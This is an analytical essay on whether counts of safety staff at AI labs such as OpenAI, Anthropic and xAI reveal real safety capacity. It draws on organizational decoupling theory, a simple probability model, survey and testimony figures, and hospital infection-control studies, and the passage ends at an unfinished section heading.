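# Whether safety team headcount says anything about an AI lab's real safety capacity

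## What safety capacity is, and why staff numbers might not show it

AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their safety staff are the people whose main job is to find, study or reduce harm from the company's AI. Outsiders seldom see these people at work, so journalists, investors and legislators tend to judge a lab by what they can count or look up, such as the number of safety staff (its headcount), who they report to, and how much money and computing power they get.

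A lab with 200 safety staff may notice if its next model is dangerous, and then fix the model or hold it back. Whether it does depends on what those staff work on and what happens to their findings.

Safety capacity is a lab's ability to find a serious hazard, report it to the people who make deployment decisions, and have their decision change because of it. Deployment decisions include releasing, delaying, restricting or withdrawing a model, as well as stopping its training. They also include release to the company's own staff, since a model can do harm inside a lab before any customer uses it.

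The words "because of it" matter because a lab that postpones a launch when its servers are not ready, and mentions a safety review in the announcement, has not shown safety capacity. A lab that has never changed a release may still have capacity, since its tests may have found nothing serious. Capacity also belongs to the whole company. It includes executives who read the test reports and are willing to delay a release by a month because of them, even though they are not counted as safety staff.

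### Four kinds of safety staff

Safety staff do very different jobs. Alignment and interpretability researchers study how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. Much of this is research whose results may not be useful until two generations of models later, if ever. Dangerous-capability testers try to find out whether a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could act on its own in ways its developers could not stop. Product safeguards staff build filters that block harmful requests, train models to refuse them, and close abusers' accounts. Ethics and policy staff work on discrimination, privacy and effects on society, draft the company's rules, and deal with governments.

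If a new model can talk an amateur through a difficult step in growing a virus, a tester with a background in biology may well find the problem, and safeguards engineers can act on it once they know. An interpretability researcher will probably never come across it, and a policy adviser will hear of it only if someone tells them. One lab with 200 safety staff might have 150 people working on safeguards for a consumer chatbot and ten testing for biological risks, while another might have close to the reverse. Their published totals would be the same, but their chances of catching the virus problem would differ a great deal.

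The kinds of safety work also differ in how much a lab would want them for purely commercial reasons. A chatbot that insults its users loses them, so a company that cared only about profit would still employ many safeguards staff, and more as its user numbers grew. Testers who recommend a delay cost the company money each time it follows their advice, so it might be tempted to keep them for appearance.

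### Departments that change nothing

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what it does or achieves. The idea goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Theorists at the time held that offices, job titles and written procedures exist because they coordinate complicated work efficiently. But field researchers kept finding organizations where people broke the rules and nobody carried out the decisions. If formal structure has so little effect on the work, why do organizations have so much of it?

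Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. People share ideas about what a proper organization contains, and law, professional training and public opinion support these ideas. An organization that contains the expected parts gets trust, money and some protection from charges of negligence, whether or not the parts do anything. Meyer and Rowan called such ideas myths because people take their usefulness for granted without checking it, though the ideas may be true.

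Safety departments are one of Meyer and Rowan's own examples. Once workplace safety became a public concern with its own laws and professions, a company needed safety rules, a safety department and a safety programme to avoid looking negligent. It also needed No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforced them. Meyer and Rowan also noticed that because nobody can say what such a department contributes to the product, accountants assume it is necessary and price it at what similar departments cost elsewhere. An outsider who measures safety by 200 safety salaries does much the same thing.

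The gap lasts because managers avoid close inspection, which would expose the conflict between ceremony and practical work. They hand the work to professionals and leave them alone, and they state goals in terms of activities instead of results. As Meyer and Rowan put it, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Data on results become scarce, and inspections become rituals too. Boards, accreditors and government agencies mostly go along with this because accepting a credential is easier than checking what lies behind it.

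This can happen without fraud, and the people in the department may work hard and believe in what they do. Meyer and Rowan argued from illustrations and listed studies that could test their propositions, but they did not measure how often departments lack real influence. They also left open whether decoupled organizations do worse overall, since people acting in good faith may fix many problems informally. Their paper gives a reason to doubt that formal structure shows influence, but it does not justify assuming that any particular department exists only for show.

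Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law in "Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures" (1992). American civil rights legislation forbade employers to discriminate but did not clearly define discrimination. Employers had to work out how to comply, and many created new offices and positions. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast episode on her work, attributes this to laws that have ambiguous terms, regulate procedures, and are weakly enforced. If an employer's new office survives a legal challenge, other employers copy it.

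In a 1999 paper, Edelman and two co-authors also found that employers set up internal grievance procedures to protect themselves from liability, even if the procedures did little to reduce discrimination. Some courts came to accept the existence of a procedure as evidence of reasonable effort, so the regulated companies had helped set the standard that they then met. Edelman's later book, *Working Law*, traced much of the course of civil rights policy to the interests of large employers.

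### Busy departments that miss the point

The gap described so far is policy-practice decoupling, in which a company has a rule it does not carry out or an office it does not use. Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) drew attention to another gap, means-ends decoupling, in which people follow the rule and do the work, but the work does not bring about the intended result. Bromley and Powell thought this second gap was both more common and more consequential. They expected organizations in this state to become more complicated internally, to keep reforming themselves, and to divert resources from their core goals as they try to monitor activities whose effects nobody can trace.

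*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes a case from the researchers' long study of an international development charity. Donor countries had begun to worry about how charities manage aid, so the charity's head office in Britain introduced a new measure, the number of beneficiaries. In response, the Asian office repeated projects that added a few thousand beneficiaries and gave up the small experimental ones it had been good at. It avoided advocacy, whose beneficiaries are hard to count, and built more toilets, with hardly any evidence that anyone's health improved. The director for Asia told the researchers that the result was a success story "in the books" but a failure "for us".

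Everyone at that charity was sincere, and a lab could go wrong in the same way. Its testers might run hundreds of evaluations per model and publish every score without measuring the hazard that matters. If investors or regulators began to reward headcount itself, a lab might hire whichever safety staff it could recruit fastest.

Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, explains where to expect this. A field is opaque when observers have trouble seeing what practices people follow, tying policies to outcomes and measuring the results. His example is voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for fish or timber. Some studies had found that these standards brought a benefit, while others had found a modest benefit, none, or a negative relation. Wijen argues that designers face a trade-off. To stop companies from adopting a standard only on paper, they make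 the rules concrete and uniform and attach strong incentives to them. But rigid rules suit complicated and varied problems badly, so better compliance can leave the goal further away. The argument is conceptual, and he also suggests ways to soften the trade-off, such as getting companies to take on the goal as their own. If it applies to labs, outside pressure could get idle safety teams working, but on the wrong things.

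Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to grouping the two gaps together. They argue that a policy which a company carries out and which fails is simply ineffective, and that calling this decoupling mixes two incompatible traditions in social science. An outsider judging a lab doesn't need to settle the theoretical dispute, but the distinction matters because the two gaps need different remedies. Observers who check and impose a penalty can change a lab that ignores its testers, but if the tests cannot detect the hazard, checking whether the lab ran them won't help, and someone has to invent better tests.

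### Gaps that open by accident, and gaps that close

A company's practice can fall short of its policy without anyone intending it. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units worked out their own responses without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intended and sometimes emerged without a plan. A safety team's reports may therefore be ignored because the company never meant to act on them, or because a product group never learned it was supposed to read them.

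A structure that a company adopted for show can also come to govern practice, a process called recoupling. Haack and Schoeneborn's second criticism of Wijen is that he treats decoupling as a fixed state, when other researchers have seen symbolic gestures lead to real changes in behaviour. Haack and Schoeneborn cite, among other works, András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), on a post-communist government agency. In the mechanism they describe, critics embarrass a company by accusing it of neglecting its own policy, and its managers publicly promise to do better. The managers then find that people can hold them to this promise, and they start to act on it.

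Something similar could happen at a lab that hired its first safety team to satisfy reporters. The team would read the lab's promises and quote them in meetings. How often the process runs to completion is unclear and depends on whether critics keep watching. But because it can happen, a lab's motive for creating a team is poor evidence of what the team can do five years later.

### Which of the conditions labs meet

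Together, these writers expect empty structures under fairly specific conditions. Outsiders must expect the structure, reward an organization for having it, and find its results hard to judge. The structure must also interfere with something the organization badly wants to do, or the organization would have no reason to keep it from affecting its work. Inspection must be weak, and any relevant law must be vague, procedural and poorly enforced.

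Labs clearly meet the expectation condition. If a company announced a powerful new model and admitted that none of its staff worked on safety, customers, legislators and recruits would demand an explanation.

Outsiders can judge the results of some kinds of work more easily than others. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, who are harder to discredit as faulty products. Product safeguards are more like cars, because anyone with an account can try to get past a filter, and people do so within hours of a release. Preventing rare catastrophes is more like schooling, because we would see a year without a disaster if the safety staff were excellent, and probably also if they were useless and the lab was lucky. The theory therefore applies more to alignment researchers and dangerous-capability testers than to the people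 who maintain the filters.

Safety work sometimes conflicts with a lab's main business. Delaying a release hurts a lab whose competitors are about to release something similar. But some alignment work makes a model follow instructions better, which customers pay for, so a lab has good reason to connect that work closely to the product. Meyer and Rowan placed organizations on a continuum, from those that survive by producing efficiently to those that survive by conforming to shared expectations. Labs sit near the production end when they build models, because buyers can compare models directly. Their work on severe risks sits much closer to the conformity end, so the same company may manage its model building tightly while its work on severe risks is ceremonial.

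The legal conditions Edelman described hold at least in part. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, meaning a set of rules for testing models for severe risks and for what must happen when a model crosses a threshold. The duty to follow the framework makes it riskier to publish one purely for show. But the developer sets the thresholds, and the penalty for a violation is at most a million dollars, which is very little for a large lab. Inspection varies most, because labs differ in how much they let outsiders see before a release and in whether those outsiders may publish what they find.

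Haack and Schoeneborn question, as Tolbert and Zucker did in 1996, whether a structure can keep its symbolic value once everyone knows it has no effect. If it cannot, ceremonial staffing works only while outsiders don't know that it has no effect. A lab that wanted only to appear safe would then do best to publish the size of its safety team but little about what happened to the team's advice.

### Three readings of the same 200 people

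There are at least three hypotheses about the lab with 200 safety staff. The cynical one is that the lab employs them because outsiders expect it to, and would release its models on the same dates without them. The favourable one is that they add to the lab's safety capacity, so a larger staff finds more hazards and changes more decisions. The third is that they are a costly signal of the lab's intent.

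A large safety staff can signal that a lab's leaders care about safety, even if no individual researcher ever finds anything. In economics, a signal is informative when it is easier to send for those who have the quality in question than for those who fake it. Safety researchers are expensive, and many of them could be building models instead. If a lab ignores them, they may also resign and say why, which is less of a risk for a lab whose leaders mean to listen. But signals can fail. Wijen notes that some scholars suspect sustainability labels of attracting poor performers, who have the most to gain from looking responsible. The same could happen with safety staff if a lab can easily afford 200 salaries.

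An outsider would see different things under each hypothesis. If the staff are ceremonial, hiring should follow scandals and legislative hearings more closely than it follows the hazards of new models. Labs should have similar job titles but widely different practices, as Meyer and Rowan expected of organizations that copy the same outside template. Their public statements should describe activities but few results. If the staff are working capacity, some releases should have changed in response to identifiable findings, and labs should miss more hazards after a large staff cut. If the staff are a signal, a lab should keep them when money is short and attention has moved on, and should also make other sacrifices that nobody forced on it.

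The hypotheses differ most clearly in their predictions about a law requiring every lab to employ 200 safety staff. Under the working-capacity hypothesis, the law would help because the new staff would find problems. Under the ceremony hypothesis, it would only add people to the payroll. Under the signal hypothesis, it would leave outsiders slightly worse off, because they could no longer use headcount to tell willing labs from unwilling ones.

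More than one hypothesis can be true of the same company. For example, its safeguards staff may provide real safety capacity while its ethics team is ceremonial. A year with no delays and no incidents is consistent with all three hypotheses.

### A chain of three probabilities

A little arithmetic helps to show where headcount enters. For a serious hazard to change a release, someone has to find it, the finding has to reach the people who decide, and they have to act on it:

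P(hazard changes a release) = P(found) × P(reported, given found) × P(acted on, given reported)

Headcount bears most directly on P(found). Suppose that each of *n* people has a chance *q* of finding the hazard, and that they search independently of one another. The chance that one person misses it is 1 − *q*, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *q*)^*n*, and so

P(found) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

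Let *q* be 0.05, and let a finding reach the decision-makers with probability 0.8. The table compares a lab that acts on a quarter of the reports it receives with one that acts on three quarters. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them at a lab.

| People searching | P(found) | Release changes, if P(acted on) = 0.25 | Release changes, if P(acted on) = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
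| 20 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 200 | over 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Going from 10 people to 40 roughly doubles the chance that the hazard changes the release, from 0.08 to 0.17. Keeping 10 people but acting on three quarters of their reports instead of a quarter raises it to 0.24. At the lab that acts on a quarter of its reports, no number of staff can raise the chance above 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20, so the hazard is less likely to change the release with 200 people there than with 10 at the lab that acts on three quarters.

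The assumption of independence overstates what large teams can find. Colleagues share training, tools and test sets, so they are likely to overlook the same things. Suppose the lab's methods cannot detect half of all serious hazards, whoever applies them. P(found) for 40 people then falls from 0.87 to about 0.44, and at the less responsive lab the chance of a changed release falls to about 0.09, hardly better than with ten people without the blind spot. In the formula, means-ends decoupling corresponds to *q* being zero for the hazard that matters, however busy the staff are. The assumption can also understate what a team can find, because some hazards come to light only when a biologist and a machine-learning engineer work together. For those hazards, a second person may be worth far more than the first.

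*n* is the number of people in a position to find this hazard, not the headcount reported in the newspaper. For the virus problem, the lab with 200 safety staff but only ten biological testers therefore belongs in the top row.

The formula also treats the three factors as separate, but they may be connected. A bigger team might have more influence in meetings, or its findings might have to pass through more layers of management. Under the signal hypothesis, the factors are connected because leaders who hire many safety staff also act on reports. If one lab has 10 people and acts on a quarter of its reports, and another has 40 and acts on three quarters, their chances are 0.08 and 0.52. An outsider who knew only the headcounts and the results would attribute the whole difference to the 30 extra people. But if the smaller lab hired 30 more people and changed nothing else, its chance would rise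 only to 0.17.

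## How to count a lab's safety staff

An outsider needs a value for *n* to apply that formula to a real lab, but the largest labs seldom publish one. Journalists have counted staff themselves, a nonprofit has sent out questionnaires, and researchers have tried to estimate the number from what labs publish. Each method counts different people, so two counts of the same lab can differ by a factor of six even if neither contains a mistake.

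### A columnist's tally

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She called her staffing comparison "a rough estimate". Her full column is behind a paywall, but according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary on a news-digest site, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four labs employ.

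Mentat adds that Olson did not disclose how she counted or define "safety". It puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three. If she used similar figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had about 170 between them. That total seems plausible for their research and testing teams, but low if it was meant to include everyone who builds filters or closes abusers' accounts.

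The number for OpenAI does include such people. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, described the company's safety groups at the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a post from The Verge's live coverage, lists the groups he named:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations
- preparedness, which deals with OpenAI's safety framework
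- alignment
- model policy, which writes the specification of how models should behave
- other teams that carry out investigations

If the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover only researchers and testers, OpenAI looks better staffed partly because its figure includes more kinds of jobs.

Pooling the four labs also hides how much they differ. xAI accounts for only two or three of the 373 people, but the 11,000 includes its whole workforce. Leaving xAI out would raise the share, by an amount that depends on how many people xAI employs.

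Olson's figure is still good enough for an order of magnitude. Even if it is off by a factor of two in either direction, safety staff make up between 2% and 7% of these labs' combined staff, which is more than a token number. The figure can't show whether Anthropic has more safety staff than OpenAI, or whether either lab has more than it had a year ago.

The count is hard to repeat from public job profiles because OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their technical employees the title "member of technical staff", whether they train models or test them for dangerous capabilities. A search for "safety" in job titles would miss many safety researchers and might pick up people responsible for the physical safety of a data center.

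### Asking the labs

The obvious way to count a lab's safety staff is to ask the lab. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades labs twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) and sends them a questionnaire. Its question on team size has an unusually careful definition, covering teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", such as interpretability, dangerous-capability evaluations and the oversight of models more capable than their overseers. For each team, the institute asks companies to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), from longer-term research. It also asks for the approximate number of full-time equivalents among researchers and research engineers, with each person counted once, under their main team.

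Counting full-time equivalents treats two half-time people as one, which keeps a lab from inflating its total with people who attend a safety meeting once a month. Counting people by their main team prevents double counting. But the definition leaves out ethics and policy staff. It also leaves out an engineer who works on safety within a team that trains models, because safety isn't that team's main focus.

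The answers so far contain very few numbers. The table combines the summer 2025 survey with the one in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Three full-time equivalents on one team, one on another | Did not answer the survey |
| Zhipu AI, later renamed Z.ai | "Company confidential" | 10+ |
| OpenAI | Described its teams in a sentence, no number | Named eight subteams and projects, no number |
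| Anthropic | Did not answer the survey | Named four areas "and more", no number |
| Google DeepMind | Did not answer the survey | Answered the survey, but this cell is blank |
| Meta | Did not answer the survey | Named two teams, no number |

Future of Life Institute records show that participation rose from three companies in summer 2025 (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu) to five that winter (Cumming, 2025, *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*) and five again the next summer. The extra participants have named more teams but provided hardly any more staff numbers.

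Even the few available numbers need careful interpretation. xAI's three-person team did both longer-term research and product work such as safety classifiers, so it is unclear how many of the three were researchers by the survey's definition. Z.ai's "10+" is the only number in the 2026 answers, and it has no upper limit. The company described the team as working on immediate product safety, although the question was about safety research. Meta listed its AI security team, which another lab might have left out.

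Google DeepMind's blank may be a mistake in the table rather than a refusal to answer. On the same page of the report, OpenAI's column contains an answer about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, so the table has at least one error.

xAI is the one lab where an outside report can be set beside the company's own answer. A page published by Encode, an advocacy group, describes a letter that cites Washington Post reporting of "two or three" people working on safety at xAI as of January 2026. The company had listed four about half a year earlier. The two figures come from different sources and probably different definitions, so they don't prove that anyone left. They do agree that the team was tiny. When a team is this small, the choice of definition hardly matters.

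### What a lab's silence means

Economists have a standard argument that when firms can easily prove how good their products are, only the worst will stay silent. The best firms offer proof, so buyers assume that the silent ones are not among the best. That gives the next best firms a reason to offer proof too, and so on down. If the argument applied to safety teams, it would be a bad sign that OpenAI hasn't published its number.

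A lab that withholds its safety headcount may still have a large safety staff. OpenAI left the number out of its 2026 survey answer, yet in court that same year, Kolter accounted for about 200 people. xAI disclosed its number in the survey, though its team was probably the smallest among the big American labs.

Labs have several possible reasons for keeping quiet about headcount. Because there is no agreed definition of safety staff, an honest lab that counts narrowly will look worse than a rival that counts broadly. Rivals that are hiring would like to know how big each team is. A company with 200 safety staff among several thousand employees may also expect headlines about the small percentage. Labs have faced no serious penalty from journalists or legislators for declining to answer, and the economists' argument depends on such a penalty.

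When a lab doesn't publish its safety headcount, it is also hard for outsiders to notice changes. If the lab cut its testers by a third, outsiders would find out only if someone told them. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity", but OpenAI's survey answer included no figure that could be used to work out how much it had lost.

Most labs advertise their safety teams and research rather than their total number of safety staff. This is weak evidence against the view that they employ safety staff mainly to impress outsiders, since we would expect labs with that motive to advertise the total. It is weak because a list of eight teams can also impress people, without revealing that some of the teams might have only three members.

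### Working back from publications

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates the size of the whole field, including universities and nonprofits. He listed organizations, looked at their research agendas and output, and estimated how many full-time equivalents at each one worked on AI safety. His total was roughly 1,100 people, about 600 of them in technical work. As further evidence of growth, he noted that over 300 researchers on Google Scholar now used the label "AI governance", compared with 45 in 2022. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so part of the increase may come from people who were already doing similar work and adopted the label later.

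The method works best for a small nonprofit that works only on safety, since everyone there counts, and badly for a department inside a large company. One commenter asked why the estimate included Google DeepMind but not other leading labs with safety and governance teams, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction of staff in such cases. The same commenter worked at a Cambridge research center listed with 25 full-time equivalents, and thought that perhaps a quarter of them, or about six people, worked on the governance of very advanced AI. Errors like these matter less in a total for the field if they partly cancel out, but an estimate for one lab has no other labs' errors to offset its own.

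Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures the share of a lab's publications that are about safety, rather than counting staff. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He used a language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company to see how the share changed over time.

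By this measure, OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke had expected Anthropic to come out ahead, in line with its reputation, and called its decline the biggest surprise in the data. He also cautioned that a paper in an index is different from a post on a company's front page, and that OpenAI seemed to set a higher bar for posts than Anthropic did. The method still weights every item equally.

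Readers soon found a bigger problem. Finke's program had not searched the separate blog where Anthropic's alignment researchers publish much of their work. One reader listed fifteen items that had appeared only there and said there were many others. If 29 of the 86 sampled posts, or 34%, were about safety, adding fifteen safety posts would raise the share to 44 out of 101, or 44%. The omission could also produce a false trend. If safety researchers moved more of their posts to the separate blog over the years, the safety share on the main blog would fall even though they wrote as much as before.

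Publication counts can also overstate safety's share of the work at all three companies, because labs publish much of their safety research but keep most of their capabilities work secret from competitors. A lab could have ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher and still publish mostly about safety. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its publications regardless of how it staffs its main models. One reader concluded that only private data could answer Finke's question, which seems right for comparisons between labs.

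Publication counts are an even worse guide to staff numbers. An interpretability researcher may publish five papers in a year. Someone who tests models for help with biological weapons may publish nothing because the details are dangerous, and a safeguards engineer's work mostly goes into the product. Author lists are more useful. The people named on a lab's safety papers and test reports in a given year almost certainly worked on safety for at least part of it, so an outsider can get a rough minimum by removing academics and other external co-authors and counting the remaining names.

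### Microsoft's 350 people and its team of seven

Microsoft is one of the few large technology companies to have published a total, though readers can learn little about any one team from such a figure. In May 2023 Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. The rest also had other duties.

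Two months earlier, the newsletter Platformer had reported that Microsoft was closing its Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in an October 2022 reorganization, leaving about seven, and closed the team during the layoffs of early 2023.

The team's seven people were 2% of the 350 total, so a reader who followed only the total would not have noticed that the team was gone. By the end of 2023 the total had grown to more than 400, according to Microsoft's May 2024 transparency report, and more than half of these people now worked on responsible AI full-time. If the fractions are roughly right, full-time staff grew from about 120 to more than 200 in the year the company closed the team.

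Headlines about Microsoft laying off an AI ethics team were accurate, but a reader who followed only that team would have underestimated the staff who remained. The company still had an Office of Responsible AI and well over a hundred people working full time on responsible AI. Whether the growth made up for the loss depends on whether the new people did the work of the team's seven members, which can't be determined from either headcount.

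Microsoft also counts differently from the others. The Future of Life Institute's definition would exclude many of Microsoft's 350 staff because they were lawyers, policy staff or product managers, and Olson's, as reported, would exclude the part-timers. Comparing Microsoft's 350 with OpenAI's 200 would therefore be meaningless without a breakdown of both.

### One lab under three definitions

A hypothetical lab with 4,000 employees could report very different safety headcounts depending on the definition it uses. A narrow definition includes only people who research severe risks or test for them. A broader one adds people who protect the product from misuse. The broadest includes everyone whose work could loosely be called safety.

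| Group | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Dangerous-capability testers | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Safeguards engineers | – | 85 | 85 |
| Investigators of abusive accounts | – | 35 | 35 |
| Ethics and policy staff | – | – | 40 |
| Security engineers who protect the models from theft | – | – | 120 |
| Product and training engineers who spend a quarter of their time on safety | – | – | 160 |
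| **Total** | **80** | **200** | **520** |
| **Share of 4,000 employees** | **2%** | **5%** | **13%** |

All three percentages describe the same company on the same day. The company could switch from the middle definition to the wide one and, without hiring anyone, announce that its safety staff had more than doubled.

The total also depends on whether the lab counts people or full-time equivalents. The 160 engineers in the last group spend a quarter of their time on safety, so they amount to 40 full-time equivalents. Counting them as 40 lowers the wide total from 520 to 400, or 10% of the workforce. Including contractors can raise the share. If the lab pays an outside firm for 600 content reviewers and counts them in both its safety staff and its workforce, the wide share by headcount becomes 1,120 out of 4,600, or 24%.

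The percentage also depends on whether safety staff are counted as a share of all employees or only of technical ones. Suppose that 1,600 of the 4,000 employees are technical and the rest work in areas such as sales, finance and law. The 80 people under the narrow definition are then 5% of the technical staff. The middle definition also gives 5%, but of the whole company, so a critic and a press officer could both quote 5% while counting different groups of people.

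The choice of definition can even reverse a ranking. A second lab with 1,000 employees might have 50 safety staff under the narrow definition, 60 under the middle one and 70 under the wide one. Its safety share would be higher than the first lab's on the narrow count (5% against 2%) but lower on the wide count (7% against 13%). Anyone who ranks labs by safety share should check whether the order stays the same under each definition before drawing conclusions from it.

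### A count that others can check

An outsider should define safety staff according to the hazard they are worried about. Someone worried about the virus problem would count the biology testers among the invented lab's 25 testers, and someone worried about theft of the model would count the 120 security engineers. No definition naturally fits a general question about the lab's commitment to safety, so the best an outsider can do is choose one, say which groups it includes, and apply it to every lab in the comparison.

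A safety count and the total workforce it is divided by both need dates, because labs grow so fast that a figure can be out of date within months. The Information reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, while OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. If a lab doubles in size but keeps the same 200 safety staff, its safety share halves. Mentat mentions a report, published three days after Olson's column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its total headcount during 2026. Dividing a safety count from March by a workforce from December will therefore give a share that is too low, perhaps by almost half. The year of a count also matters more as AI systems take over part of the testing, since 25 testers in 2026 may get through much more work than 25 testers did in 2023.

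Central and embedded staff should be counted separately. Central staff work on a team whose main purpose is safety, so outsiders have some chance of finding them through team pages, author lists or testimony. Embedded staff work inside product or training teams and are very hard to identify from outside. If a lab moves 30 researchers from its alignment team into product teams, a single total would hide the move, and a central count alone would make it look as if 30 people had left. The researchers may carry on with the same work closer to the product, or their new managers may gradually give them other things to do.

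The result should be a range, because nobody outside the lab knows how much time embedded staff spend on safety. For the invented lab, an outsider might learn of the 200 central staff under the middle definition and the 160 embedded engineers, but not that the engineers spend a quarter of their time on safety. If that share could be anything from a tenth to a half, the engineers add 16 to 80 full-time equivalents, for a total of 216 to 280, or 5.4% to 7% of the workforce. If the same method gives 230 to 290 a year later, it would be wrong to report growth, because the ranges overlap and the lab may have lost safety staff.

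For OpenAI, such an entry would list about 200 people in 2026, according to Kolter's account in court, working on safeguards, testing, alignment, model policy and investigations. It would mark the size of each group and the number of embedded staff as unknown. The xAI entry would list two to four people in research and product safety combined between summer 2025 and January 2026. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind would each list the lab's teams and give, as a minimum headcount, the number of its own employees who signed the year's safety papers and test reports.

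## Whether more safety staff bring better results where results are measured

Outsiders could learn more from OpenAI's headcount of about 200 safety staff if they knew what an extra person usually achieves, but no AI lab publishes the data needed to work that out. A direct test would have to count the harm done by models from many labs with safety teams of different sizes, over enough years for differences to show. Hospitals and employers have produced records of this kind for decades, and official inquiries have examined what happened after NASA and the social network X cut their safety staff.

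### One nurse for every 250 beds

The best evidence for headcount comes from American hospitals in the 1970s. Patients often catch infections in hospital, for example from catheters or in surgical wounds. Hospitals had set up programs to detect and prevent these infections, but nobody knew whether the programs worked, so the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) began the Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial (hospital-acquired) Infection Control, or SENIC. According to *Public Health Focus*, a 1992 CDC review, researchers surveyed every US hospital about its program in 1976 and also examined the records of more than 339,000 patients at 338 randomly chosen hospitals.

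Haley, Culver and colleagues (1985), in *The efficacy of infection surveillance and control programs in preventing nosocomial infections*, compared infection rates in 1970 with those in 1975–76, allowing for other differences between the hospitals and their patients. They found that programs reduced infections by 32% if they had all of these components:

- organized surveillance, combined with vigorous efforts at control
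- at least one full-time infection-control nurse for every 250 beds
- a physician trained in infection control
- a system for telling surgeons how often their patients' wounds became infected

In hospitals without effective programs, the infection rate rose by 18% over the same period. A hospital whose rate stayed flat had therefore probably prevented some infections, but an outsider who saw only that hospital's figures might have thought its nurses were achieving nothing.

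The 32% is the effect of the whole package, not of the nurses alone. SENIC compared programs and did not trace how each one worked, but there are clear reasons a nurse would need the other components. With 250 beds to cover, she has time to visit the wards and notice that wounds keep getting infected after one kind of operation. She doesn't perform the operations, though, and a surgeon may ignore her advice on technique. A trained physician can tell an outbreak from a chance rise in infections and is better placed to argue with other doctors. Surgeons who see their own infection rates learn that they have something to fix. In the chain of probabilities for a lab, the nurse mostly raises the chance of finding a hazard, while the physician and the reports raise the chance that someone acts on it. *A review of health system infection control measures in developing countries* also lists the use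 of infection data in decisions among the factors that mattered in SENIC.

The measures that worked also depended on the type of infection. Effective programs against surgical wound infections included reports to surgeons, while urinary, bloodstream and lung infections required other combinations of measures. In the mid-1970s, only 0.2% of US hospitals had programs that worked against all four types, according to the CDC. A hospital could have enough nurses and still protect its patients poorly against pneumonia, just as a lab with 200 safety staff can have too few biologists.

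The financial difference between a partial and a full program was also large. CDC cites an estimate that a program cost $60,000 a year per 250 beds in 1985 dollars, or $243 million nationwide, while the infections cost about $4 billion. A program that prevented 6% of infections would therefore roughly pay for itself, and one that prevented 32% would save about five times its cost.

The SENIC researchers did not assign programs to hospitals at random, so hospitals that adopted all the components may also have had better managers. A program could change what doctors and nurses write in patients' charts, and so change how many infections researchers find there. *Effect of an infection surveillance and control program* describes a separate study that the SENIC team ran in one hospital because of this concern. The ratio is also old. Four American professional societies noted in their 2025 *SHEA/APIC/IDSA/PIDS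 multisociety position paper* that hospitals have since become much larger and more complex. They recommend enough staff to complete all of a program's tasks, which is harder to check than a number per bed.

More recently, *Hospital Context Determinants of Variability in Healthcare-Associated Infection Prevalence* (2024) found that hospitals with more infection-control nurses and doctors per bed had more recorded infections. This may not mean that the staff do harm. The study suggests that better-staffed hospitals may detect more of their infections, or may have hired the staff because they already had a problem. It looked at hospitals at a single point in time, and it cites evidence that surveillance first raises recorded rates and lowers them only after about five years. SENIC avoided some of these problems because its researchers read the charts themselves and compared two periods.

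### Making diversity somebody's job

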